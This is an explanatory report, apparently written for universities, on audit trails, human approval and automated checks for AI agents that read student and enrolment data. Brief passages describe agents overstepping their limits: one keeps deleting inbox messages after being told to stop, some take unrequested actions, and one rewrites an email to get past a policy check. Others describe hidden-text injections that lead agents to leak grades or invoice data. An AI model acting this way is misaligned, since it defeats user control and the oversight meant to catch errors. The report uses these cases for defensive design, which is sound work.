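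An agent's explanation is still worth keeping if the trail labels it as the agent's own account. A reviewer can then test it, for example by repeating the request with the tables in a different order.

### The fields and the questions they answer

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work on which fields an audit record needs, and stresses that software should create each record when the event happens rather than reconstruct it at the end of the task. Combining its guidance with Wharton's logging rules and the needs of a report gives ten fields.

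| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Authorising user | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Agent and model version | Which software did the work? |
| Request | What did the person ask for? |
| Scope and duration granted | What could the agent reach, and until when? |
| Tool called | How did the agent reach the data? |
| Query text | What exactly did the agent ask the database? |
| Records or categories touched | Whose data did it read or change, and what kind? |
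| Result | What came back, or what error? |
| Approval | Who approved the step, and what did they see? |
| Output version | Which document did people receive? |

Each entry also needs a time and a run number that every system shares. If one agent passes work to another, the run number has to go with it, or the trail will show the second agent's query without showing who started the task.

Commercial products already record much of this. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants can include the user, the agent and model versions, each file the assistant opened, the file's sensitivity label, and whether the access succeeded. The common fields do not include the text of a database query, so a university would need to get that from its data warehouse.

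### A disputed retention rate

Suppose the dean's report shows that civil engineering kept 102 of 120 students, or 85 percent. The head of civil engineering objects that her own count gives 88 percent. With invented details, the trail for the report looks like this, and every entry has the run number 7714:

| Time | System | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Reporting site | The dean requests retention by department |
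| 10:01 | Authorisation server | The agent receives read access to engineering enrolment data for 15 minutes |
| 10:03 | Agent | Version 3.2, with its model version, calls the query tool; the entry includes the full query |
| 10:03 | Warehouse | The query runs on the 15 September census copy, reads 640 students' enrolment data and returns six rows |
| 10:06 | Reporting site | The dean receives version 1; no approval on file |
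| 14:20 | Email | The dean sends version 1 to the department heads |

A reviewer reads the query and finds no condition that excludes transfer students. Of the 120 students, 20 had transferred in, and 14 of those returned. Without the transfer students, the department kept 88 of 100 students, which matches the head's figure. The university's definition of retention covers only first-time students, so the agent made a definition error.

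Without the query text, the trail still shows who asked, which table the agent used and that the answer was 102 of 120. But the reviewer can't tell whether the query included transfers or counted someone twice, or whether the department head made the mistake. Repeating the request may not help, because the agent may write a different query. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a database call logged without its query or results as "covered" but not "recoverable".

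Removing the approval field from an audit trail makes it impossible to check rules that require approval. Suppose the university's analysts must approve any retention figure before a dean circulates it. With the field in place, a circulated figure with no recorded approval shows that the dean broke the rule. Without the field, nobody can tell from the trail whether the analysts approved the figure. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the record can't show whether anyone broke the rule, no matter how many events it holds. Before an agent goes live, a university can therefore check that the trail has the fields needed to test each of its rules.

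The trail should include failed attempts too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, a reviewer can't tell an ordinary message from one the agent rewrote to get past the check.

### Matching three logs

A request through an MCP server should leave an entry in the agent's log, the server's log and the destination system's log. Wharton wants all three logs in one central repository so that staff can compare them.

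| Agent's log | MCP log | Destination's log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Entry | Entry | Valid flow |
| Missing | Entry | Entry | Unapproved agent access |
| Missing | Missing | Entry | Unapproved agent access |

The second row could arise when someone connects a personal AI account to the university's MCP server. The university has no log from that account, so the request appears to have no source. In the third row, the agent has also bypassed the MCP server. Wharton wants staff to review and remedy unapproved access. It also wants them to investigate the reverse case, where an entry in the agent's log has no match at the destination. This may mean that data is leaving the university or that someone has misconfigured a system.

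The third row works only if the destination can tell agents from people, because an adviser who opens a record on the website herself also leaves an entry only at the destination. Wharton's rule that agents use a separate route would make this possible, except when an agent uses the adviser's browser session.

A valid flow shows only that the request took an approved route. If hidden text in a student's letter leads an agent to fetch a whole seminar's grades, all three logs may still have an entry. The contents of those entries would not match, because the adviser asked for a summary of one letter and the destination returned grades. Wharton suggests comparing the request and its authorisation with the access and the response, partly to detect such attacks.

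For a ChatGPT agent that reads from Canvas, the course website, Wharton would need a team with access to the logs of ChatGPT, the MCP server and Canvas, and with time to act on what it finds. Wharton expects that this may limit how many systems it can connect.

### When Copilot left no entry

All of this assumes that each system records what it should. When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a file, its audit log should name that file. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training, was testing a feature that relied on the log and noticed that the file was sometimes missing from it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that a user could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file.

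Another researcher had reported the problem about a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it in August 2025, but told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft did not inform customers. In a later test, reported in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log named the file even when the user asked for no link.

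A departing university employee could have used this to read a spreadsheet of student records without the file appearing in the log, and an honest employee could have done the same by accident. A privacy officer investigating a leak from that spring would find no entry for the file and might wrongly conclude that nobody had used Copilot to open it.

Datadog, a monitoring software company, found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, the tool the University of Kansas recommends for building agents. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), four kinds of administrative change left no audit record in late August 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation log and published the new version unnoticed. Microsoft fixed the logging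 for all four, but by November two were again not being logged reliably. The problem remained in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce it.

A university's own settings can also cause gaps. SANS Institute's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot's audit activity silently disappears from a security team's tools if nobody has subscribed to the right feed. Staff can test for such gaps each week by asking an agent to open a harmless file in several ways and checking that every attempt left an entry.

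A survey by Salt Security suggests that few organisations can trace their agents' activity well. Campus Technology's *Unexpected AI Agent Activity Reported by Nearly Half of Organizations* (2026) reports that 12.5 percent of more than 380 security and technology professionals said their organisation could consistently trace an agent's complete activity. More than 60 percent said reconstructing the previous day's activity would take hours or days of manual work. The survey was not about universities, and Salt Security sells products that secure the connections agents use, so it benefits if customers worry about those connections.

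In the survey, 49.8 percent of respondents had confirmed or suspected an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Like the figure from Delinea's survey, this includes suspected cases, which organisations with incomplete audit trails would find hard to confirm or dismiss.

### Recording access without copying student data

Wharton asks for detailed logs of every agent request, but it also wants agents that handle FERPA records to retain none of the data. A university can do both if it keeps the trail itself and stores references to the data instead of the contents. When an adviser's agent reads Maya's grades, the entry can record her student number, the category "grades" and the time, but not the grades themselves. In its list for MCP servers, Wharton likewise asks for the categories of data accessed, not the values.

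Vendors' audit logs often record identifiers without the content of conversations. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's audit log holds an identifier for the conversation but not its text. Anthropic's exported audit logs give identifiers for chats and projects but not their titles or contents. In both cases, authorised staff may be able to retrieve the text separately.

A reference is useful only while it leads to the data the agent used. If the registrar corrects Maya's grade in December, a reviewer who follows an October reference to the live record will find the new grade. So the trail must record the date or version of the data, and the source system has to keep earlier versions. A report made from totals is easier to record, because the university can usually save the result itself.

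Requests and queries can also contain student data. The request "Why is Maya failing chemistry?" includes her name, and the resulting query probably includes her student number. Deleting those details would make it impossible to investigate improper access to her record, so a university has to restrict who can open these entries and record each time someone does.

Copies of data outside the audit trail may be a bigger problem. When Anthropic's Cowork agent runs on a user's computer, it stores the conversation history there, and Anthropic says administrators can't centrally manage or delete it. A university with a carefully designed central log could still have student records in conversations on hundreds of laptops.

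The right retention period depends on when someone is likely to ask questions. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, but the period varies with the customer's licence and settings. If the dean's report dates from 12 October, its audit trail would be deleted around 10 April, months before the next year's figures led anyone to question the report. This default is also slightly shorter than the six months the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

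Keeping everything for longer also has risks. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that if records show an assistant opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files. A university could keep the dean's query, counts and approval for several years, but delete conversations about individual students much sooner unless there is an open complaint or records request.

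### Altered and lost entries

A trail is weak evidence if the people or agents it covers can edit it. Neither the agent nor the staff who run it should have permission to change or delete entries. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. The next level is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. The two higher levels use hashes and signatures.

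A hash is a short string calculated from text, and changing even one character produces a different string. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If an administrator later adds the missing transfer condition to the query in run 7714, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The administrator could recalculate all the later hashes, so the university should regularly store the latest one somewhere administrators can't reach. With digital signatures, outside auditors can check the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

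Keeping an audit trail adds little delay and takes little storage. Nian and colleagues report that one system, which checked each tool call and wrote a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a run with a thousand recorded steps would need about half a megabyte, assuming 512 bytes per step.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never added to it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that a log silently lost 9.66 percent of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32 percent when eight did. A university may also have many agents running at once. Software can number each request before it runs, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the sequence.

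### Whether the trail becomes surveillance of staff

A complete record of an agent's work also shows what a named employee asked and when. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a service that gives an organisation's compliance team the prompts, responses and tool calls from each session, along with the user's verified identity and email address. An adviser might use the same agent to check a student's credits and to draft a complaint about her manager. If the manager could read the transcript, the adviser would have good reason to use a personal account instead. The university would then also have no log of her work with student records.

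The case for logging is strongest where the agent accesses institutional data. Students have an interest in the university knowing who opened their records, and the log can also protect staff. If someone accuses an adviser of looking up a neighbour's son, the log may show that she asked a general question and the agent opened the son's record during a search.

Wharton suggests that a university that respects the privacy of a request may be able to record only that the request and its result occurred and were related. Such a record would keep the adviser's complaint private, but it would not have explained the dean's retention rate, because the reviewer needed the query. The university need not treat queries and prompts alike, however. A warehouse query is university business and seldom reveals much about the employee, while a prompt may contain anything she chose to type.

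A university can routinely keep queries and tool calls, and read prompts only for a stated reason and with the agreement of someone outside the employee's management chain. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes an event stream that would partly support this. The stream records tool calls, files read or changed, and whether a person or the software approved each action, with a user identifier that links the events to the fuller transcripts. Staff should know what the university records and who can read it. A rule against using the trail to measure their productivity would make them less likely to avoid the approved agent.

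## Human approval before an agent acts

An audit trail helps staff only after an agent has acted. To step in earlier, they can approve each change before the agent makes it or watch the agent while it works.

### Approval, supervision and review

*Approval* is a person's decision to allow a particular action before it happens. *Supervision* means watching an agent as it works and being able to stop it, and *review* means checking its work afterwards.

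Suppose an agent misreads a rule and starts clearing 300 registration holds at one a second. An approver who spots the mistake beforehand prevents all 300 errors. A supervisor who notices after 40 seconds and stops the agent prevents 260. A reviewer who reads the log on Friday prevents none, but can restore the holds and correct the rule before the next run. If the agent had sent 300 emails instead, the reviewer could apologize for them but not take them back.

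Supervision works only if the agent is slow enough for someone to react. The University of Kansas tells staff to watch agents closely and stop them at the first unintended change, but warns that an agent often finishes a mistake before anyone can intervene. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A stop button therefore has to cut off the agent's access, because the agent may ignore a message telling it to stop.

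People who use agents every day mix three kinds of oversight. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Some set limits in advance, some followed the work as it happened and some checked the result, and they looked less closely when they were short of time or trusted the agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. This suits a programmer at the screen, but not a report that runs at night with nobody watching.

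### What counts as approval

Clicking "approve" is a real decision only under certain conditions. If an agent proposes to change Maya's chemistry grade from C to B, the approver must:

- see the proposed change, including the student, the course and both grades;
- understand it, which here means knowing why the grade should change;
- have time to check it;
- be able to refuse;
- suffer no penalty for refusing.

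Many products ask for approval without showing what the action would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some ask only "Allow this action?", while most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine but allows whatever code the file contains. A registrar who sees "Run update_records.py?" can't tell from that prompt which students' grades would change.

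The approver may also need to know what happened earlier in the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden text in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can't tell from the request that the file contains data the user prohibited. The same could happen with student grades sent to an accreditor.

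The remaining conditions depend on management. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes realistic time for each task, a maximum workload per shift, no other duties while reviewing, and formal authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Penalties can also be indirect, because if a manager counts how many cases an adviser clears per hour, each refusal counts against her even though no rule forbids it. Wharton wants managers to allow for careful checking and to require it.

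### Rowan's handshake and a batch of 400

Rowan University is building an AI Advisor application around what its data team calls the "AI to Human Handshake". The team explains in EDUCAUSE Review that the software gathers information from several systems, checks schedules and the student's progress, and prepares suggested actions. It then pauses while the adviser reads a summary of what the software is about to do and decides whether to proceed.

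For one student, this can meet all five conditions, but only if the summary matches the pending change. A model's account of its own work isn't reliable enough to ensure that. Hossain and colleagues propose that separate software record and display the exact action, then check again if any detail changes after the approval.

Rowan's rule also lets a person approve transactions in bulk, but the team doesn't describe what the approver would see. If a department renumbers a course, the agent might prepare 400 changes to next term's registrations. An adviser who spent ten minutes on the batch would have 1.5 seconds per change. The typical time with the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested was 33 seconds, and at that rate she would need three hours and 40 minutes.

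A reviewer who approves a list of 400 cases is in practice approving a rule, such as "move everyone in the old course to the new one", and trusting that the list follows it. That is legitimate if she knows she is doing it, but the audit trail shouldn't record her approval as a judgment on each case.

A registrar who must approve an agent's plan to move 400 students from an old course to a new one can check whether the rule behind the changes is right and whether the number makes sense. If the old course had 380 students, she should ask where the extra 20 came from. Checking 20 changes at random is a weak test, because it would miss every error about two times in three if eight of the 400 were wrong. Software can compare every change with the rule and list the exceptions, such as students who would exceed their credit limit.

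If an agent recommends a major to each of 400 students, a reviewer cannot approve all the recommendations by approving a single rule, because each one rests on a separate judgement.

### Admissions at Edith Cowan University

Edith Cowan University in Australia receives about 70,000 admissions applications a year. According to an October 2026 iTnews article, the university is building a system called AI Advantage to help with them. The system compares the course requirements with the application form, uploaded documents and existing records, then recommends an outcome and shows the evidence. People review the recommendations, and uncertain or complex cases go to an experienced assessor.

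The university wants the system to make some offers automatically. Peter Corbett, its director of student administration, is "reasonably confident" that not every case needs a person. iTnews gives no error rate or staffing figures, so estimating the time available per case requires assumptions, for example that each assessor works 220 days a year and spends six hours a day on applications, and that half of the applications arrive within 40 working days.

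| Full-time assessors | Minutes per case, yearly average | Minutes per case, busy period |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 22.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

An assessor may be able to compare a simple application with its transcript in eight minutes, but two minutes is enough to read the recommendation and hardly enough to read the documents behind it. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, says that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and a tight schedule, as reported by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

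Automatic offers could give assessors more time for each application. If the system settled 70 percent of applications without an assessor, ten assessors would have an average of 38 minutes for each of the other 21,000, provided the university kept all ten. But the system sends people only the cases it marks as uncertain, so no assessor would see its mistakes in the rest. An applicant who received an offer in error might turn down a place elsewhere. While people still make the decisions, the university can measure how often the system would make such mistakes, but only if assessors don't simply follow its recommendations.

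### Whether a human in the loop makes an agent safe

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve an agent's important actions. The EU AI Act's oversight duty and many campus policies rely on something like this argument:

1. The agent cannot take a harmful action until a person approves it.
2. The approver can recognise a harmful action.
3. The approver refuses every action they recognise as harmful.
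4. A refused action does not happen.
5. Therefore, an agent with a human in the loop is safe.

Human approval often fails because people switch it off. Claude Code normally asks before it runs commands, but a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. A university can largely solve this problem by locking the approval setting centrally.

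People who are asked to approve an agent's actions may not stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic had an outside company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. This decline reflects approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve.

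An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 percent. Anthropic was arguing for making that check its new default, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. A registrar also understands "change Maya's grade from C to A" much better than many people understand a computer command, so 13.6 percent is probably too pessimistic an estimate for campus work, although registrars probably get fatigued too.

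Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite contrary evidence, is a separate problem. It can affect even an alert assessor on her first case of the day.

Yan's study tested the second and third premises together. People without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Although all the descriptions were in plain language, participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6 percent of these seven actions.

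Some of them may have just wanted the lounge pass. That excuse is weaker on campus. An adviser might welcome an agent's offer to look up a student's family income, but approving the lookup doesn't give her a legitimate educational interest in that information.

Refusing an action stops that exact action, but the agent may reach the same result by another route. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. An adviser who refuses an email to a student's parents shouldn't have to refuse a text message to them a minute later.

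### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies also create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that front-line staff will catch its errors, then blame the staff when they don't. Green proposes requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

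The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), the international association of privacy regulators, resolved that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adds that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its makers have fixed it.

Human approvers do catch some mistakes. Yan's participants stopped more than half of the unwanted actions, and college advisers have caught mistaken alerts about students they knew. But the evidence shows that approval can't replace a login with limited permissions or a well-tested agent. A registrar's office could apply Green's standard by giving its staff some of the agent's past errors to review and counting how many they notice.

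### Better and fewer approvals

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the design of the approval screen matters by dividing 80 volunteers among four designs. Each volunteer decided whether to approve six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
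| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, but the improvement from the first to the last is large. The last design takes about 17 seconds longer per decision than the first and leads to a few more refusals of harmless requests. Nearly a quarter of unsafe requests still got through with the best screen.

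A university could go further and make the approver compare the agent's proposal with the original request. For a grade change, the screen could show the instructor's form beside the current record and require the registrar to enter the grade from the form, so that she could not approve the change with an absent-minded click. If her entry differed from the agent's proposal, the system would block the change. Hossain and colleagues did not test this, so a university would have to find out whether staff start copying the agent's figure instead of reading the form.

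The other remedy is to ask users for approval less often. According to Anthropic, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to run commands or take other single steps. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan may give people more to disagree with, but the contrast suggests that they engage when the question is worth their attention. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, lets the automated check handle his own coding but reviews each action that affects another team.

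Reducing the number of requests does not help by itself. Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule (always allow, always ask or never allow) for each of four kinds of action. They then faced 11 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the requests. Participants felt in control under every design, so staff satisfaction is poor evidence that approval works.

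It therefore seems better for data stewards to set the rules than for each user to. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order, in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Salerno and colleagues warn against loosening the rules because someone keeps clicking "approve", as the clicks may reflect fatigue rather than a preference.

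Automation bias needs a different remedy, because an assessor can't forget a recommendation she has seen. She can instead record her own decision before seeing it, an approach Green also discusses. This saves no time, so it makes sense for a sample of cases. If Edith Cowan did it for one application in 20, at 20 minutes each, the 3,500 cases would take about 1,170 hours, slightly less than one assessor works in a year under the earlier assumptions. The university would learn how often its assessors' decisions differ from the system's recommendations, and could examine those cases to see which was right.

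The EDPS checklist also includes planting errors and recording how well staff respond. If a university plants 50 errors and its staff catch seven, its approval step works no better than the one in Anthropic's experiment.

### Which actions universities reserve for people

The University of Vermont requires a person to oversee any action that could have a large impact. Its examples include changing data or a system, writing to people outside the university, and taking a financial or operational step. It advises staff to approve important actions before they occur. Read literally, the list of examples is broad enough to cover both a new grade and a corrected phone number, and a person who had to approve every such change would soon tire.

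Kansas asks units to go through a documented review before they automate advising, admissions, grading, HR or finance. This puts the scrutiny on the decision to use an agent at all, as Green wants. Kansas doesn't list the actions that need individual approval, so each unit has to work out which steps a person must approve.

Wharton calls it "insufficient oversight" when the agentic system itself chooses which actions need human approval, unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk. A model that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it, and hidden instructions could affect both judgements.

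Anthropic's results complicate this position, because its automated check is also a model and caught many more dangerous commands than people did. Wharton's rule still suits a university, where most actions should pass through narrow tools. The tool that changes grades can require approval every time, whatever the model produces. An automated check can then screen the remaining actions for problems.

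### Grading actions by their consequences

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sorts automated decision projects into four impact levels, partly by how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. An older version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes effects at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

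A university could grade individual actions by asking three questions. The most serious answer sets the grade. The numbers of people are only a starting point.

| Grade | Can staff repair the harm? | People affected in a day | Legal or financial effect | Control |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Low | Fully and quickly | Up to 10 | None | The agent acts, and staff review later |
| Medium | Partly | 11 to 500 | Indirect | One person approves the action, or the rule and list for a batch |
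| High | Slowly or not at all | Over 500 | Direct | The agent only prepares, and two people check independently |

The two independent checks follow the European Data Protection Supervisor's recommendation for decisions with legal effects. Counting the people affected each day prevents an agent from staying in the lowest grade by clearing 400 holds one at a time.

Removing a single library hold on registration is low grade if the tool confirms that the book is back, since the library can restore the hold. Placing a registration hold is at least medium grade because the student may lose a seat in a required course, and removing the hold later won't restore the seat. If losing the course could make the student lose financial aid, the action is high grade.

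A grade change can be hard to undo. A database can restore the old grade in a second, but the university may already have sent out a transcript or withdrawn a scholarship. The change is therefore high-risk, even though it affects only one student. The instructor decides whether to make it, a second person checks the form against the record, and the agent does the paperwork.

When a reminder email gives the wrong deadline, a second message that arrives in time usually corrects it. A reminder to one student is therefore graded low, one to 300 is medium, and one to 4,000 is high, because a wrong date would mislead so many people at once.

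How much review a batch of messages needs also depends on their content. The University of Arizona describes an agent that finds students who need follow-up and uses their current records to draft a personal email to each, which a person then reviews and sends. Each of 300 such drafts could contain a different error or reveal private information, and checking them all at 33 seconds each would take nearly three hours. If only the name and date vary, one person can approve the template and the list of recipients, then spend the time saved on the few emails that mention grades.

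## Checking reports produced without supervision

Suppose an agent starts querying the data warehouse at two every Monday morning in autumn, when nobody is available to approve its steps, and leaves the deans a report on enrolment and retention by six. It alters no student records, so the main danger is a wrong figure that looks normal. The university can guard against this before the run, during it and before anyone relies on the report.

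### Approved queries and control totals

A weekly report covers the same questions each time, so the agent doesn't need to write new queries. An analyst can write and test each query once, and the data steward can approve it together with its definitions. The agent then fills in the term, runs the query and writes the commentary.

The commentary can still be wrong. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a company's data agent and found that one version's written answer contradicted the query result in 11 of 150 runs. Having ordinary software copy the figures into the text is safer than having the model retype them.

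An approved query can also go out of date. If the registrar later adds a status code for exchange students, a query that lists only the old codes will omit those students without showing an error.

A control total, a trusted figure that the numbers in a report must add up to, can catch errors such as double counting. If the official autumn census counted 20,000 students but the department figures in the report add up to 20,640, the agent may have counted 640 students with two majors twice. The software holds the report until someone has found the cause. Figures from the frozen census copy should match exactly, but the university has to allow some difference in figures from live records, such as a normal week's withdrawals.

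Control totals for small groups catch more errors than a single total for the whole university. The engineering dean's report listed 120 new students in civil engineering, while the official count of first-time students was 100. Checking the total for each department would have stopped that report before the dean sent it out. But this check misses errors that cancel out. If the agent swaps 30 civil engineering students with 30 from mechanical engineering, both departments' totals will still be correct, but their retention rates may be wrong.

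### Repeated runs and test questions

Staff can ask the agent the same question several times in separate sessions. If the answers differ, at least one is probably wrong. Kolli and colleagues asked 50 business questions three times each, and the more capable version of their agent changed its tables or its interpretation on 41 of them.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence of correctness, because an agent that misunderstands "freshmen" may misunderstand it the same way every week. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had a model write eight queries for each of 800 questions, then measured how often various signals ranked a correct query above a wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Agreement among the eight queries scored between 61 and 68 percent, while checking whether a query ran and returned rows scored exactly 50 percent.

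Rerunning an approved query tests the data rather than the agent. Two runs on the frozen census copy should give identical figures, and if they don't, somebody has changed the copy.

The software can also add questions whose answers analysts have already verified, such as last year's retention rate for each college. If the agent gets one wrong, the software holds the whole report. This catches faults that affect many answers, such as a broken connection or a changed model, but it can't catch a mistake that affects only one new question. Kolli and colleagues took a few hours to write and review each test question. At three hours each, a set of 50 would take an analyst about four weeks.

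### Limits, labels and review

Limits on time, cost and the number of queries stop a run that has gone wrong. The more capable agent in Kolli and colleagues' test reached its limit on tool calls in 24 of 150 runs. When a run reaches a limit at night, the software should deliver a failure notice instead of a partial report. It should also alert someone if nothing has arrived by six.

An undefined term is another reason for an agent to stop. In their survey of data agents, *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that agents tend to guess what a vague request means because they lack a sound rule for when to ask. An agent running at night has nobody to ask, but it can leave blank the figure that depends on the term and put its question in the report.

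Until someone has reviewed the report, each page and exported table needs a label, for example "Unreviewed. Produced by an agent on 5 October from the 15 September census. Totals match." A label on the cover alone is lost when a dean copies a chart into a slide. People also get used to labels and stop reading them. The university can also store the review status as a data field, so that a finance system can reject unreviewed enrolment figures when it copies them automatically.

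An analyst should review any report before it leaves the university. Silent errors look reasonable, so the analyst needs to do more than read the report for plausibility. The analyst can calculate the main figures from another source before looking at the agent's, read any query that is not on the approved list, and check that every written claim follows from a number. Reviewers can tire, like approvers, so the earlier checks should leave them as little routine work as possible.

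### How RADAR rejects a bad query

Some of these checks can run while the agent works, after each step. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system released in September 2026 that sits between a data agent and its data.

The agent has to submit each step as a typed operation, a request in one of eight fixed forms. These include forms for loading a table, inspecting a column, running a query and submitting the answer. Each request specifies its inputs, so RADAR can identify which tables a query will use. After each step, RADAR records what it observed, such as the column names, the number of rows and the values in a column. Before it runs a query, it compares the query with those records.

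Suppose an agent is counting international students and writes the filter `visa = 'International'`. It has already inspected the column, which contains six values, including F-1 and J-1 but not "International". Without a check, the query would run and return no students. RADAR rejects the query and returns the list of real values, so the agent can correct the filter.

RADAR rejects a filter value only if it has a complete list of the column's values:

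```
Different values in column: 6   Values on record: 6   → reject a value not on record
Different values in column: 6   Values on record: 4   → not enough evidence, so no check
```

RADAR also limits how many values it lists, so the check works better for a column of visa types than for a column of surnames.

Other rules cover joins and empty results. In one test, a baseline agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it left out the matching condition and produced 25 rows instead of five. RADAR stopped the same step and prompted the agent for a condition. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR gives the agent the relevant values but lets it decide what to do, because an empty result may be correct.

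Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work. Both used the same language model on 1,054 tasks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those it delivered a wrong result that looked normal. RADAR made 289 of these silent errors. It also left only 24 tasks with no result, compared with 84 for DS-STAR, so it did not avoid errors by refusing to answer. With its checks and repairs switched off, RADAR made 377 silent errors, so most of the reduction depended on those steps.

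Silent errors still affected 27 percent of all tasks, not counting answers that were only partly wrong. Errors in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent of delivered results, but errors in choosing which data to include fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent.

If the agent counting international students filters for F-1 visas but omits J-1, the query still passes a check that its filter values exist in the column, because F-1 does. A query that doesn't exclude transfer students also passes, because it contains no wrong value to reject. Such omissions are hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps in a chain of reasoning were the hardest type of error for both human reviewers and models to detect. A control total would catch these two omissions if the university has an official figure for the same group.

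### Scoring how an agent reached its answer

A correct figure can also come from a bad method. Kolli and colleagues designed their evaluation to detect this by examining the trace, the saved record of an agent's queries, results and errors. It works as follows:

1. An expert writes a model answer for each question. It specifies the tables, dates and filters to use, the steps to take, an acceptable range for the figure and any claims the agent must not make.
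2. The agent answers each question several times in separate sessions, and the software saves every trace.
3. Staff discard runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a broken login.
4. Software scores each requirement as yes, partial, no or unknown.

A "yes" counts as 1, a "partial" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0. Evaluators leave unknowns out of the average and report them separately. For example, an agent with six yeses, two partials, two noes and five unknowns scores 7 out of 10, or 70 percent, but the evaluators could judge only two-thirds of the requirements. Reporting both numbers lets readers see when a high score covers only a few easy requirements.

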